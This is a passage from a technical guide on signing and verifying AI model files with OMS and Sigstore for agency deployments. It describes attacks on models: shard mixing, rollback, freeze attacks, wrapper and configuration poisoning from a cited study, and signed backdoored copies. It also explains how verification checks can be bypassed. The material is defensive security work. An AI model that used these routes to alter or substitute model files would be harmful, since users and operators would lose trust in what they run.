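The result in the third row depends on whether the tool runs with `--ignore_unsigned_files`, an option added in version 1.1.0 that skips any file not in the manifest. This is convenient if the agency keeps its own notes or logs next to the model, but it also lets an attacker add a chat template or a Python script without causing a failure. Moving the agency's own files to another directory is safer.

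An attacker who understands the format might also edit `model.sig`. Suppose they change the first weight shard and write its new digest, 3f79bb7b, into the manifest. The list now matches the files but not the root digest. If they also recompute the root digest, steps 2 to 4 would succeed, but the check fails in step 1 because the statement is no longer the one the vendor signed.

### Why one manifest is stronger than a signature on each file

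A publisher could instead sign each file separately and upload four signatures. Changing a byte in any file would still break that file's signature. But nothing would tie the four files together, so, as Red Hat points out, users could mix and match signed files.

Suppose the toy publisher releases version 1 and then version 2, with new weights in both shards, and signs every file separately each time. An attacker on the download site combines the first shard of version 2 with the second shard of version 1. All the signatures are valid, but nobody trained or tested the resulting model. It might produce obvious nonsense, or it might be slightly worse without users noticing. The attacker could also restore an old tokenizer with a known flaw, or remove a file and its signature. With separate signatures, the recipient has no signed record of how many files there should be.

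With OMS, a set of files mixed from versions 1 and 2 matches neither version's manifest, and a missing file shows up as a missing entry.

Packing the whole release into one large file and signing that would also keep the parts together. Red Hat objects that after a small edit to a configuration file, the publisher has to sign and redistribute the entire package, and every user has to download it again. An OMS publisher also needs a new signature after any edit, but that signature covers a short list of file hashes, and users download only the edited file and the new `model.sig`.

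An attacker can replace all of version 2 with all of version 1, including the old `model.sig`, and the check will still pass, because the vendor signed version 1 and the manifest has no expiry date. The agency can catch this only with an up-to-date list of approved digests.

### Coverage

The *coverage* of a signature is the set of files listed in its manifest. A valid signature gives no evidence about any other file, even one in the same directory.

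The signer decides which files the signature covers, mainly through the ignore list. Since version 1.1.0 the library has recorded ignored paths in the signature and skipped them automatically during verification. This prevents false alarms, and an attacker cannot add a path to the list without breaking the signature. But verification can succeed without the recipient learning that the publisher left something out. If a publisher ignores a folder of helper scripts, anyone who can write to that folder can change the scripts or add new ones without causing verification to fail.

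The default exclusions also need care because a `.git` folder can contain hooks, scripts that Git runs automatically at certain points. In their examples, Sigstore and Red Hat both delete this folder before signing, and an agency should delete it from the deployed copy.

The only sure way to know which files a signature covers is to read the manifest. Red Hat shows how to do this with two common command-line tools, one that extracts the payload from `model.sig` and one that decodes it. For the toy release, the manifest would list four entries under `resources` and `README.md` under `ignore_paths`. A real model's `resources` list is worth checking for the chat template, the tokenizer, the generation settings and any Python files.

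*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) examines what can go wrong when a signature covers only the weights. The researchers ran fifteen language and vision-language models with their weights unchanged. They altered only the wrapper, which is the script that builds the prompt and formats the answer, and a configuration file that the wrapper reads. Together the two files changed what users saw, but the change was not apparent from either file alone. The researchers kept the changes harmless, for example adding a banner to the answer.

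Arif and colleagues list partial signing, which covers only the weights, as a defense that does not block the attack. On the five models in the main test, the altered output appeared in 91 to 100 percent of cases with no defense and in 75 to 82 percent when the signature left out the wrapper and configuration file. They attribute the drop to how programs displayed, parsed or filtered the output, so it is weak evidence that partial signing helps.

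They conclude that signing the whole bundle, including the wrapper and its metadata, and checking it when the model is used would close the gap. They did not measure this, but argue that it follows from the design. The argument is sound as far as it goes, since any altered file would no longer match its digest, but it depends on two conditions. The first is that the signer's own copy is clean.

The second condition is that the signed set includes the wrapper. Many wrappers are part of an application, not the model's release directory, so an OMS signature on that directory does not cover them. In the dam example, the vendor's manifest would include the label list and the image settings, but the code that turns the classifier's scores into a report for inspectors is probably in the container image, which needs its own signature. The example plan therefore lists both under SI-7(15).

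Covering more files is not always better, however, because some files have to change after release. A publisher may want to add an attestation (a signed statement about the model, such as a scan report or test result) months after signing the model. Some projects collect attestations in one file that grows over time, and if the manifest includes that file, each addition breaks the model's signature. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean, a contributor to the library, proposes leaving such files out of the manifest and giving each attestation its own signature. Somebody could then delete an attestation without the model's signature check failing, so under the proposal, recipients who need a particular attestation should refuse any model that lacks it.

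The project leaned the other way in 2025, when Maruseac and colleagues announced the specification and planned to put more information into the signature itself, such as training data sources, model version and hardware. Either design could work for an agency. Under the 2025 plan, a single signature check would cover both the files and the description of how the publisher trained the model. Under ralphbean's proposal, the model check covers only the files, and the agency has to find and verify each of the other statements separately.

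## Whose signature it is: keys, certificates and Sigstore identities

An OMS check starts from a key or an identity that the recipient has chosen in advance. If the recipient chooses badly, the check can succeed on a model that the supposed publisher never released. Success establishes that a particular key signed the manifest. The dam agency wants to know that its vendor meant to release this model, and for that three more things must be true:

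- The key belonged to the vendor at the time of signing.
- The person or program that used it had permission to sign releases.
- The vendor intended this version to go out, and did not, say, sign a test build by mistake.

Cryptography alone cannot confirm any of them. OMS's methods for linking a key to a name give evidence for the first, and the other two depend on how the vendor runs its releases. Liu and Tsai (2026) note in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a third party that compresses a model can sign a backdoored copy just as validly as an honest one.

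### Three ways to link a key to a signer

The simplest method is a bare key pair. The public key has no name or expiry date, so the agency has to keep its own record of whose key it is. This suits two parties with a contract, since the vendor can supply the public key with the paperwork. The signer can also keep the private key in a hardware device that never releases it. Sigstore's library connects to such devices through the standard PKCS #11 interface and accepts keys on three NIST elliptic curves (P-256, P-384 and P-521).

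A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named person or organization. A certificate authority issues it, and the authority's own certificate may come from a higher authority, up to a root certificate that the recipient trusts directly. An agency that trusts one root can check many signers without collecting each signer's key. OMS also accepts self-signed certificates, which key owners issue to themselves, but these prove no more than a key without a certificate.

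The verification command that Maruseac and colleagues document takes a root certificate but no signer's name. If the root belongs to a whole department, the command could accept a signature from anyone with a suitable certificate under it, including a contractor on an unrelated project. The agency should also check the name in the certificate, or use a narrower authority that issues certificates only to model publishers.

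Sigstore keyless signing links the signature to a login, such as an email account or an automated build job. The signer has no long-term key to lose, but anyone who takes over the login can sign.

| | Bare key pair | Certificate chain | Sigstore keyless signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient needs beforehand | The public key | A root certificate and the signer's name | Sigstore's root keys, the signer's identity and its login provider |
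| Signer must protect | The private key | The private key | The account or build workflow |
| Ending trust | Recipient deletes the key | Certificate expires, or the authority revokes it | Recipient changes its list of accepted identities |
| Public record of signings | None | None | Yes, on the public service |

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends keyless signing as the default for every machine-learning pipeline. A federal agency must also consider CM-14, which requires an approved certificate, something a bare key does not have. A keyless signer gets a new certificate for each signature, so the agency cannot approve every certificate in advance. It can instead approve the issuing authority and a list of identities. The agency should record this in its security plan, because an assessor may otherwise look for a fixed list of certificates.

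### Keyless signing step by step

Two Sigstore services do most of the work. Fulcio is a certificate authority for login identities, and Rekor is a transparency log of signatures. The identity itself comes from an outside provider, such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, through OpenID Connect (OIDC), the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons. If an employee of the dam vendor signs as release@damvendor.example, the process goes like this:

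1. The signing tool generates a key pair in memory. It never writes the private key to disk, according to Sigstore's *Security model*.
2. The employee logs in, and the provider returns an identity token. This is a short signed statement that gives the employee's identity, the provider's name (the *issuer*) and an expiry time. It also names Sigstore as the intended audience.
3. The tool sends Fulcio the token, the public key and a signature over the identity in the token. The signature proves that the tool holds the matching private key.
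4. Fulcio fetches the issuer's public keys, checks the token and the proof, and writes the public key, identity and issuer into a certificate.
5. Fulcio enters a preliminary copy of the certificate in a public certificate log, then adds the log's signed receipt to the final version, as Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview* explains. The certificate is valid for 10 minutes.
6. The tool signs the model's statement.
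7. The tool sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, which records them and returns proof of the entry. The tool saves the certificate and proof in `model.sig` and discards the private key.

An agency may run the model for years after the certificate expires, so it needs evidence that the vendor signed it within those 10 minutes. The original Rekor supplied a signed timestamp itself. The newer version leaves this to a separate timestamp service, according to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*. If the vendor's certificate runs from 14:00 to 14:10 and the timestamp is 14:02, the signature still passes three years later. If someone copies the private key from memory and uses it at 15:00, the timestamp falls outside the certificate's lifetime and the check fails.

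The verifier therefore checks several things before it hashes any files:

- Fulcio issued the certificate, and the certificate log contains it.
- The identity and issuer in the certificate match the ones the recipient named.
- The signature is valid under the public key in the certificate.
- A trusted timestamp falls within the certificate's lifetime.
- The Rekor entry exists and matches the signature.

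According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, if nobody has compromised Sigstore, a valid signature shows that the signer logged in with the stated identity at the stated time, but not that this person should have had access to the account or should have signed the file.

### Why the recipient must name the signer

Anyone can open an account with one of these providers and sign a model. Suppose an attacker replaces the dam classifier and signs the new version as attacker@mail.example. Fulcio issues a genuine certificate, Rekor records the entry, and every check succeeds except the comparison of the signer's identity with the expected one. A recipient who skips that comparison will accept the attacker's model. One of Sigstore's code libraries names the option to skip it `WithoutIdentitiesUnsafe` to warn programmers. The OMS command takes both `--identity` and `--identity_provider` for Sigstore signatures.

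The issuer matters because more than one provider may be able to vouch for the same address. If the agency accepts release@damvendor.example from any provider, an intruder who breaks into one of them can sign as the vendor, even if the vendor has never used that provider. Naming the issuer limits the risk to the provider the vendor uses.

The recipient also has to decide which Sigstore instance to trust. Sigstore notes that anyone can set one up, and a careless or hostile operator could issue certificates for any identity. The agency should therefore get the instance's root keys by a separate route, as it would a bare public key.

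Loose identity matching can undo all of this. Cosign, Sigstore's general-purpose signing tool, lets users give a pattern instead of an exact identity. The pattern `^https://github.com/damvendor` matches the vendor's repositories, but also those of an account called `damvendor-models`, which anyone might register. Adding a slash after `damvendor` excludes such accounts. Exact matching can fail over capitalization. IBM's instructions for its Granite models print the signing address in lower case in the text and with capitals in the command, and a tool that compares the two character by character will treat them as different.

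The agency should not take the expected identity from the signature file or from an unprotected download page. Sigstore's *The Importance of Verification* recommends that publishers post it somewhere that only trusted people can update. The Python Software Foundation, for example, publishes a table of its signed releases with each release manager's email address and issuer. For a federal purchase, the contract is a good place to list the expected identity. The dam agency might accept the classifier only if release@damvendor.example signed it, through the vendor's own login provider and the public Sigstore instance, and its digest is not on a list of withdrawn versions.

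### Stolen keys, hijacked accounts and former employees

A transparency log records signing events but not whether the publisher authorized them. How much it helps in an attack depends on what the attacker has stolen and whether anyone reads the entries.

Someone who steals a bare private key can sign until every recipient stops trusting the public key. The OMS bundle doesn't show whether a signature was made before or after the theft, because for this method it holds only the public key. An authority can revoke a certificate whose key was stolen, but the agency has to look up the revocation, and the OMS commands that Maruseac and colleagues show include no option for doing so. The cleanest recovery is for the vendor to sign its current releases again with a new key. A log would not help, since the thief has no reason to use one. With keyless signing, a stolen key stops being useful within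 minutes because the timestamp check rejects later signatures, and this is the only case where the log and timestamps prevent misuse.

An attacker who hijacks the account release@damvendor.example gets a genuine certificate and can sign an altered model that passes every check. The log doesn't prevent the attack but makes it discoverable, as an entry under the vendor's name that the vendor did not create. Sigstore recommends two-factor login for signing accounts, but OIDC has no way to check whether an account uses it, so the agency has to ask the vendor. The vendor can regain its account, but nobody can remove an illegitimate entry from Rekor, according to the abstract of a talk at KubeCon (2025), a conference on cloud software. Recipients who stop trusting the identity will also reject the vendor's good releases, so they need a blocklist of the bad digests instead.

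Many publishers sign from an automated job, so the signing identity is the path of a workflow file plus a branch, such as `https://github.com/damvendor/classifier/.github/workflows/release.yml@refs/heads/main`. There is no password to steal, and a copy of the job in another repository has a different identity. But anyone who can edit the main branch, or the files the job reads, can obtain a signature from the right identity, and the log entry will look like a normal release. To detect this, the publisher has to compare the log with its own release records, as *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* (2026) suggests. The paper's proposed responses to a malicious event include revoking the compromised key, stopping deployments and alerting downstream users.

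An attacker might register a look-alike publisher name, such as `damvendor-ai`, on a model hub and sign everything properly. The log entries would be accurate, and the real vendor's monitoring would probably miss them because Sigstore's monitoring tool matches exact identities by default, so the agency has to catch the problem by naming the expected signer.

When an employee who signs releases leaves, the vendor has to replace any bare key they used, because they may still have a copy. If staff sign through work accounts, the vendor can close the account, and earlier signatures stay valid, which is normally what everyone wants. The vendor cannot close a private Google account, so if a release was signed through one, recipients should accept that identity only for the releases it is known to have signed. They can check this against a list like the Python Software Foundation's, which ties each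 release to one person. Giving a departed employee's address to someone new is risky because the new holder can sign under the same identity.

An insider who can use a company's signing identity can sign models even when signatures are logged, and the log only gives the company a chance to notice. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* makes too strong a claim when it says that logging prevents a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them.

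Someone has to check the logs for unauthorized signatures. Fulcio does not monitor its own certificate log. According to Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions*, Purdue University runs a monitor on Rekor, but it checks that the log remains append-only, not whether a publisher authorized an entry, which only the publisher can know. An agency buying a signed model should therefore ask the vendor which identities it monitors and how soon it would report an unexpected signature. The agency can also monitor the vendor's identity itself and ask about releases it has not heard of.

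Sigstore's free monitoring tool, `rekor-monitor`, may miss signatures on models. According to the *Threat Model* page, the tool can search for identities only in log entries of type `hashedrekord`, but OMS signs a DSSE envelope, for which Rekor has a separate type, `dsse`. The developers have since upgraded it for Rekor v2, but a vendor should still sign a harmless test model and confirm that an alert arrives before relying on the tool.

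Fulcio is also a target, because an intruder who controlled it could issue certificates for any identity that recipients would accept. The false certificates would appear in the certificate log, and Sigstore could recover by using its root keys to withdraw trust in Fulcio's key. Five people hold the root keys offline, and changing the top-level keys requires three of them.

### Approved algorithms and validated modules

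Federal agencies must meet two cryptographic requirements that people often confuse. The algorithm must be NIST-approved, and the module that runs it (a software library or hardware device) must have passed testing under the FIPS 140 standard. SP 800-53 covers the choice of cryptography in control SC-13, which is in all three baselines.

OMS can easily meet the first requirement, since NIST approves SHA-256 and elliptic-curve signatures (ECDSA) on all three curves the library accepts. The second takes more work because the library depends on the Python package `cryptography`, and the prebuilt copies on the public Python index include their own build of OpenSSL, which is not a validated module. An agency can install a version built against a validated module and keep its signing key in a validated hardware device. Under NIST's transition schedule, modules tested to the older FIPS 140-2 moved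 to a historical list in September 2026, so buyers should now look for FIPS 140-3.

National security systems must also follow the National Security Agency's Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0), announced in September 2022. The suite is meant to protect against quantum computers that could work out an elliptic-curve private key from its public key. Nobody has built one, but weapons and intelligence systems stay in service for decades.

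For signatures, CNSA 2.0 specifies ML-DSA-87, a post-quantum algorithm. For software and firmware it also allows LMS and XMSS, which rely only on hash functions. Those two need careful handling, because each key consists of many one-time keys, and using any of them twice can let an attacker forge signatures. General hashing must use SHA-384 or SHA-512. NSA's main dates are:

- Software and firmware signing should have supported and preferred the new algorithms by 2025, and should use them exclusively by 2030.
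- New purchases for national security systems must comply from 1 January 2027, unless NSA makes an exception.
- The algorithms become mandatory throughout these systems by the end of 2031, again with possible exceptions.

OMS does not meet these rules. The library's 1.1.1 release offers no SHA-384 option for file digests, and its package page lists only elliptic-curve keys. A P-384 key would have met the previous CNSA suite's signature rule, but the manifest's SHA-256 digests would not have met its hash rule. Adding ML-DSA-87 signatures to OMS would not be enough either, because the digests would still use SHA-256. SHA-256 is not broken, so the gap affects compliance and long-term safety margin but is not a practical weakness today.

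| Requirement | OMS with the agency's own key or certificate | Public Sigstore service |
|---|---|---|
| NIST-approved algorithms | Yes, with the default hash | Yes; Cosign uses ECDSA P-256 |
| FIPS-validated modules | Possible, but the agency must arrange it | Partly outside the agency's control |
| CNSA 2.0 hash sizes | No | No, for OMS manifests |
| CNSA 2.0 signatures | None documented | No, with Cosign's ECDSA P-256 keys |
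| Verification without a network | Yes | Yes, with a local copy of the root keys |

In the meantime, a military program can check the vendor's OMS signature on an unclassified system, compute SHA-384 digests of the same files, and sign the list of digests with an approved CNSA 2.0 tool. The classified system then checks the second signature. The program should keep the original `model.sig` and the result of the first check, because the second signature shows only that the program approved the files.

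Civilian agencies have longer. A NIST draft from 2024 proposes to disallow ECDSA and RSA signatures after 2035.

### Networks that cannot reach a public log

Many classified networks are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks, so nobody on them can use the public Sigstore service to sign. A military program might not want to use it anyway, because Sigstore publishes each file's digest, signature and certificate, which would reveal who signed a model and when. An isolated network has three practical options.

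*Offline bundles* suit models that an outside vendor has already signed through the public service. Rekor returns its proof at signing, and Sigstore advises users to store it with the signature so the verifier need not contact the log. The verifier still needs Sigstore's root keys, which an administrator can carry across as a file. That file goes out of date. Sigstore plans to replace its public log periodically, each time with a new address, and a verifier with old root keys could reject a genuine signature from a newer log. Worse, it would still trust a key that Sigstore had revoked. Whoever brings in a new model should also bring a fresh root file, obtained separately from the model. The OMS command can read trust settings from a local file through `--trust_config`, but the agency should test it on a disconnected machine because Sigstore tools often fetch updates by default.

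*A private Sigstore instance* lets people on the isolated network sign with their local logins. The agency runs its own Fulcio, log and login provider and points the OMS tool at them with the same `--trust_config` option. Red Hat sells a product for this, Trusted Artifact Signer, and *RHSA-2026:37283* (2026) announced general availability of its model-signing tool on 9 July 2026. Because no outsider will watch a private log, one administrator who controls the certificate authority, the log and its monitor could forge a signature and hide the evidence. The agency should therefore give those jobs to different people.

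*Agency certificates* need the least equipment. The Defense Department already runs its own certificate authorities, and OMS can verify a signature against a root certificate stored on the isolated network. Without the log, the agency should keep its own record of what each certificate holder signed. It also has to bring updated revocation lists onto the isolated network.

### Who signs models now

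NVIDIA is the clearest example of a publisher signing at scale. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog with OMS since March 2025. Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* lists NGC among deployments of Sigstore, but users following NVIDIA's instructions check the signature against a certificate rather than a login identity.

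The instructions have users download that certificate from the same NGC service that distributes the models. An agency should confirm it with NVIDIA by another route and then keep its own copy, as with any key that arrives alongside the file. NVIDIA's announcement omits the word `certificate` after `model_signing verify`, and without it the tool defaults to Sigstore signing. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* gives the fuller command.

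The signed models shown in the announcement include Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature shows that NVIDIA released this copy, but not that it matches Meta's original.

IBM signs Granite models keylessly, using an IBM address and its own login provider, and calls the feature experimental. Red Hat also documents how to verify Granite models, using keys from its customer portal. An agency that receives a Granite model should therefore decide whether it expects IBM's signature or Red Hat's.

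Google's Kaggle, another model hub, tested a different arrangement with OpenSSF, whose *Case Study* (2025) describes it as a prototype. The hub signs each model during upload with the uploader's hub identity, and access lists determine who may sign for an organization. This removes nearly all the work for publishers. But the model is not signed until upload, so the signature cannot reveal a change made between training and upload. For this reason, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) recommend signing during training in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*.

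Hugging Face relies on an older method, in which publishers can sign a commit (a recorded change to a repository) with the encryption tool GPG and the site marks the commit "verified". *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21 percent. Only two verified organizations had a repository with signed commits. The study also found that any member with write access to an organization could change all of its models, so a model under a company's name might not have had the company's approval.

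*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) compared Hugging Face with three software registries. Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, so the study had to rely on the site's "verified" label. Both studies predate OMS and counted GPG signatures, so they don't show how many publishers use OMS today.

Since June 2026, automated jobs on GitHub, GitLab and similar systems have been able to prove their identity and publish to Hugging Face without a stored password, according to the company's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026). This makes stolen upload credentials less likely, but it does not give downloaders a signature to check.

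The abstract of *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster* (DevConf.CZ, June 2026) says that AI models are "almost never" signed and verified. That is a practitioner's impression, not a count, but it fits the short list of publishers above. An agency that requires a publisher's signature on every model will have few openly released models to choose from, unless it can persuade other publishers to sign.

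## Where and when the signature is checked

A signature protects users only if someone checks it, and publishers mostly leave that to the user. IBM tells Granite users to run a verification command after the download. NVIDIA signs its catalog so that customers can verify models independently, but the files load even if a customer skips the check. Most serving software opens the weight files without checking for `model.sig`.

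A model hub could check the signature for its users. Sigstore expects hubs to show the result on the model's page, so that users can either rely on it or repeat the check. The result applies only to the hub's copy at the time of the check, not to the copy that reaches the agency or the one that a server loads three months later.

### From the download to the GPU

Suppose the dam agency runs its classifier on Kubernetes, a system for running containers on a group of machines. Kubernetes runs software in pods, which are sets of one or more containers that run on the same machine and can share files. The agency keeps the vendor's release in a storage bucket on its own network, and each new pod downloads the model from there.

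| Step | What reads the weights | What an attacker could still change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator copies the release from the vendor's site to the bucket | The administrator's download tool | The copy in the bucket |
| Kubernetes decides whether to accept the pod | Nothing | The copy in the bucket |
| A component in the pod downloads the files | That component | The copy on the pod's disk |
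| The serving program loads the model | The serving program | The copy in main memory |
| The weights move to the GPU, the processor that runs the model | The GPU, and usually the CPU | The copy in GPU memory |

A check covers only the bytes that the checking program reads. The administrator can verify the vendor's signature in the first step, but anyone with write access to the bucket can replace the weights the next day. A later check leaves fewer chances to replace the weights, but a failure is more disruptive because a server is already waiting for the model. The agency can check at both points.

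### Why a check before scheduling can miss the file

Before Kubernetes schedules a pod (assigns it to a machine), programs called admission controllers can read the pod's description and reject the pod if it breaks a rule. This works well for container images because the description can name an image by its digest. The controller checks for a valid signature on that digest, and the machine later accepts only an image that matches that digest.

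Model files often arrive by a different route. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines KServe, a common platform for serving models on Kubernetes. A KServe user usually gives the model's address in a bucket or on a hub. KServe then adds a small container, the storage initializer, which downloads the files and exits before the model server starts.

The admission controller finishes before this download begins. It can read the address, but an address, unlike a digest, does not identify specific file contents. Even if the controller hashed the files at that address, the bucket could return different files when the initializer downloads from it a few minutes later.

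Kliukovkin compares four ways to deliver a model in KServe. In two of them, Kubernetes itself pulls the model as a container image, so an admission check can tie the approved digest to the delivered files. Current tools need extra configuration to find the image reference in the newer of these two methods. In the other two, the storage initializer downloads the model, from a bucket or hub in one case and from an image registry in the other. Packaging a model as a container image is therefore not enough to tie the approved digest to the delivered files if the initializer fetches it.

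He recommends checking the reference before scheduling if that check can bind the files, and otherwise checking in the component that downloads them. For ordinary buckets and hubs, that component is the storage initializer, the only part of KServe that handles every downloaded byte. He proposes that it verify an OMS signature, a pinned digest or both before the model server starts. The storage initializer already decrypts encrypted models.

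Kliukovkin proposed this design and wrote two of the four delivery methods, so he is not a neutral judge of it. The KServe community was still reviewing the proposal when he published. Even so, the argument for checking the signature at this location is strong, because no earlier component has the files.

Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an operator (an add-on that automates a task) that inserts a container into a pod to check the model's signature. If the check fails, the pod does not start. The operator covers only pods that have a particular label when Kubernetes creates them, so a pod without the label starts unchecked. An agency that uses the operator should add an admission rule that rejects unlabeled model servers. Sigstore calls the software alpha, and it accepts only one verification policy per namespace (a subdivision of a Kubernetes cluster).

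Kliukovkin does not settle whether the vendor should sign an encrypted model's weights before or after encrypting them. If the vendor signs the plain weights, the initializer must decrypt the files before it can check them. If the vendor signs the encrypted files, the initializer can check them first, but the check does not cover the decryption step. The agency and the vendor have to agree on one order, because each order needs a different signing process.

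### Pinning a digest or checking a signature

Digest pinning means writing the expected digest into the pod's configuration, so that the initializer rejects any other files. A model is usually a directory, so the pinned value has to cover a list of files. Kliukovkin suggests pinning the digest of the OMS statement inside `model.sig`. That digest should stay the same if the vendor re-signs the same files with a new key, whereas the digest of `model.sig` itself would change.

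Pins and signatures stop different attacks. Suppose the agency has approved version 3 of the classifier:

| Event | Pinned digest | Vendor's signature |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker alters a weight file in the bucket | Rejects the file | Rejects the file |
| An attacker replaces version 3 with version 2 and its original signature | Rejects version 2 | Accepts version 2 |
| An attacker substitutes a different model that the vendor signed | Rejects it | Accepts it |
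| An attacker replaced the model before the agency recorded its digest | Accepts the attacker's model | Rejects it |
| The vendor releases version 4 | Rejects it until someone updates the pin | Accepts it |

The second row is a rollback, a form of replay attack, which works because an OMS manifest has no expiry date. An attacker benefits if version 2 has a known weakness, such as failing to detect cracks in wet concrete. The third row also relies on a genuine signature. If the vendor sells a rust-detection model as well, a policy that checks only the signer will accept it.

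Kliukovkin proposes that the policy state the expected model name, and the version if there is one, as well as the signer. The name and version must be inside the signed statement, or an attacker could edit them. An OMS statement includes the model's name, but the layout described earlier has no separate version field. A vendor could include the version in the name, as in "crack-classifier-3", and the agency's tool would then have to compare that name with the one it expects. If every release were named "crack-classifier", checking the name would stop the rust model but not the rollback.

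In a freeze attack, someone who controls the bucket keeps offering version 3 after the vendor has withdrawn it. The pin, the signature and the version all match, so the agency has to learn about the withdrawal another way, such as through a notice that the contract requires. Kliukovkin lists freshness as an unsolved part of his design.

A pin is secure only if attackers cannot edit the configuration that contains it. His design assumes they cannot edit the pod's description or the cluster's policies, so pins need the same separation of duties as the list of approved digests. Pins also work poorly with Hugging Face addresses that follow a branch, because the publisher can update the branch at any time. Every new pod will then fail to start until someone reviews the new files and changes the pin.

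For most agencies, the best arrangement is probably to verify the vendor's signature when a release arrives, test the model, and then pin its digest and check the model against it at every later start.

### What happens when the check cannot finish

A verification tool may not produce a result because the signature file is missing, the tool crashes, or it can't reach the root keys it needs. A system that *fails closed* treats these cases as failed checks and does not start the model, while one that *fails open* starts it anyway.

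Failing open makes the signature almost useless against someone who controls the storage, because they can replace the weights and delete `model.sig`. Kliukovkin's proposed enforcement mode therefore blocks startup on every error. He also describes a warning mode, which starts the pod and reports the problem, but he intends it only as a temporary step for existing systems and says it should not count as a security control. An assessor might easily mistake one mode for the other, since both log that verification ran.

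In his design, the central platform team sets the policy for the whole cluster and can vary it by namespace, but individual teams cannot turn enforcement off. An agency can therefore enforce signatures for one team at a time.

When the signature check fails closed, an attacker who can delete a signature file can stop new pods from starting, and so can a network fault or an expired set of root keys. Kliukovkin accepts this risk. For a system with a high availability rating, the agency can keep a second approved copy of the model in storage that different people administer.

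### What the check costs

Reading and hashing the weights takes most of the time in verification. Kliukovkin measured this on one Amazon cloud machine with 8 virtual CPUs, 32 GB of memory and a disk limited to 125 MiB per second. The object store ran on the same machine, so the results exclude internet delays. His test files were mostly random data, sized to match models with 1, 7 and 70 billion weights at 16 bits each. The table gives median times for the two larger sizes because he considers the results for the smallest, at 2 GB, too noisy to use.

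| Method | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download only | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Hash with SHA-256 during the download | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
| Hash in a separate pass afterwards | 203.6 s | 3,406.8 s |

Hashing during the download added less than 0.1 percent to the time at both 14 GB and 140 GB, because a single CPU core can hash each piece as it arrives, much faster than the disk and network deliver the data. A separate hashing pass added 7 percent at 14 GB and 53 percent, or about 20 minutes, at 140 GB.

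The 53 percent figure depends heavily on the disk. Reading 140 GB in 20 minutes is about 120 MB per second, close to the limit of the disk he used. The smaller file fit in memory, so the second pass could avoid most disk reads. A server with a fast local drive would finish the second pass much sooner. The result for hashing during download should hold on most systems where the network or disk is slower than the CPU, though perhaps not on the fastest storage.

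SHA-256 has to process a file in order, so a tool that fetches many parts of one file at once cannot hash them as they arrive. Signing the model in 1-gigabyte pieces, which OMS allows, reduces this problem. Hashing during the download covers only the bytes that came from the network, not what the disk stored. A separate pass can catch a bad write if it actually reads from the disk.

Kliukovkin did not measure the signature check itself. The time it takes does not grow with model size, but it may involve a network request. He found that the storage initializer ran out of memory on the 140 GB model, and Kubernetes stopped it until he raised its memory limit fourfold. In a system that fails closed, operators could easily mistake such a crash for a bad signature.

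### Hashing on the GPU

Two proposals from 2025 move the hashing to the GPU, so it can happen closer to the model's use. Some systems now use technology such as NVIDIA's GPUDirect to copy files from storage to GPU memory without going through the CPU. Checking the files on the CPU then requires an extra trip through main memory, which removes much of the benefit of copying directly.

#### Sentry

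Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, hash the weights after they reach GPU memory. Ordinary SHA-256 is hard to speed up on a GPU because each step depends on the one before. Sentry uses a Merkle tree instead:

1. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes the blocks in parallel.
2. It joins neighboring digests in pairs and hashes each pair.
3. It repeats step 2 until one digest remains.

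For the largest model they tested, the 8.6-gigabyte GPT2-XL, this means about a million blocks and some 20 rounds of pairing.

A model's layers are usually scattered across GPU memory. Copying them into one continuous area before hashing would take as much extra memory as the model itself. Sentry's best method reads each layer where it is and needs only 54 megabytes of extra memory for GPT2-XL.

Gan and Ghodsi compared hashing on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU with 48 GB of memory to hashing on a 64-core AMD processor. The best GPU method was 11 to 269 times faster, depending on the model and the hash function, with the largest speedup for SHA-3. The speedup for SHA-256 was at most 30 times on this GPU, because modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256. On an NVIDIA A100, a data-center GPU, it reached 52 times for GPT2-XL.

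The paper reports speedups rather than throughput, but it says that hashing GPT2-XL on a CPU takes up to 26 seconds. If that is the SHA-3 figure, the GPU took about a tenth of a second, or roughly 90 gigabytes per second.

An agency would face several obstacles in using Sentry today:

- A Merkle tree gives a different digest from ordinary SHA-256 on the same data, so Sentry's result will not match the file digests in an OMS manifest. Someone has to verify the vendor's OMS signature first and then sign a second set of digests.
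- The tests stop at 8.6 GB. A 140-gigabyte model does not fit on one of these GPUs, and the paper gives no results for a model spread over several.
- For signing, Sentry copies the private key into GPU memory. This conflicts with keeping the key in a hardware device that never releases it. Verification does not need the private key, so an agency could use Sentry only for checking.

Sentry also checks datasets while a training program loads them. Training usually shuffles the data, so Sentry hashes each item and adds the digests together so that their order doesn't affect the total. Loading and checking together were up to 27 times faster than on a CPU for a set of small images. The total is complete only after the program has read every item, so Sentry may not detect altered data until the model has trained on it once.

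#### Intel's proposal

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) describes a design from Intel Labs that uses SYCL, a programming standard for GPUs from several manufacturers, with code tuned for Intel's Xe architecture. The design supports SHA-384 as well as SHA-256, which would help national security systems that must follow CNSA 2.0. When a model is too large for one GPU's memory, the design processes it in chunks.

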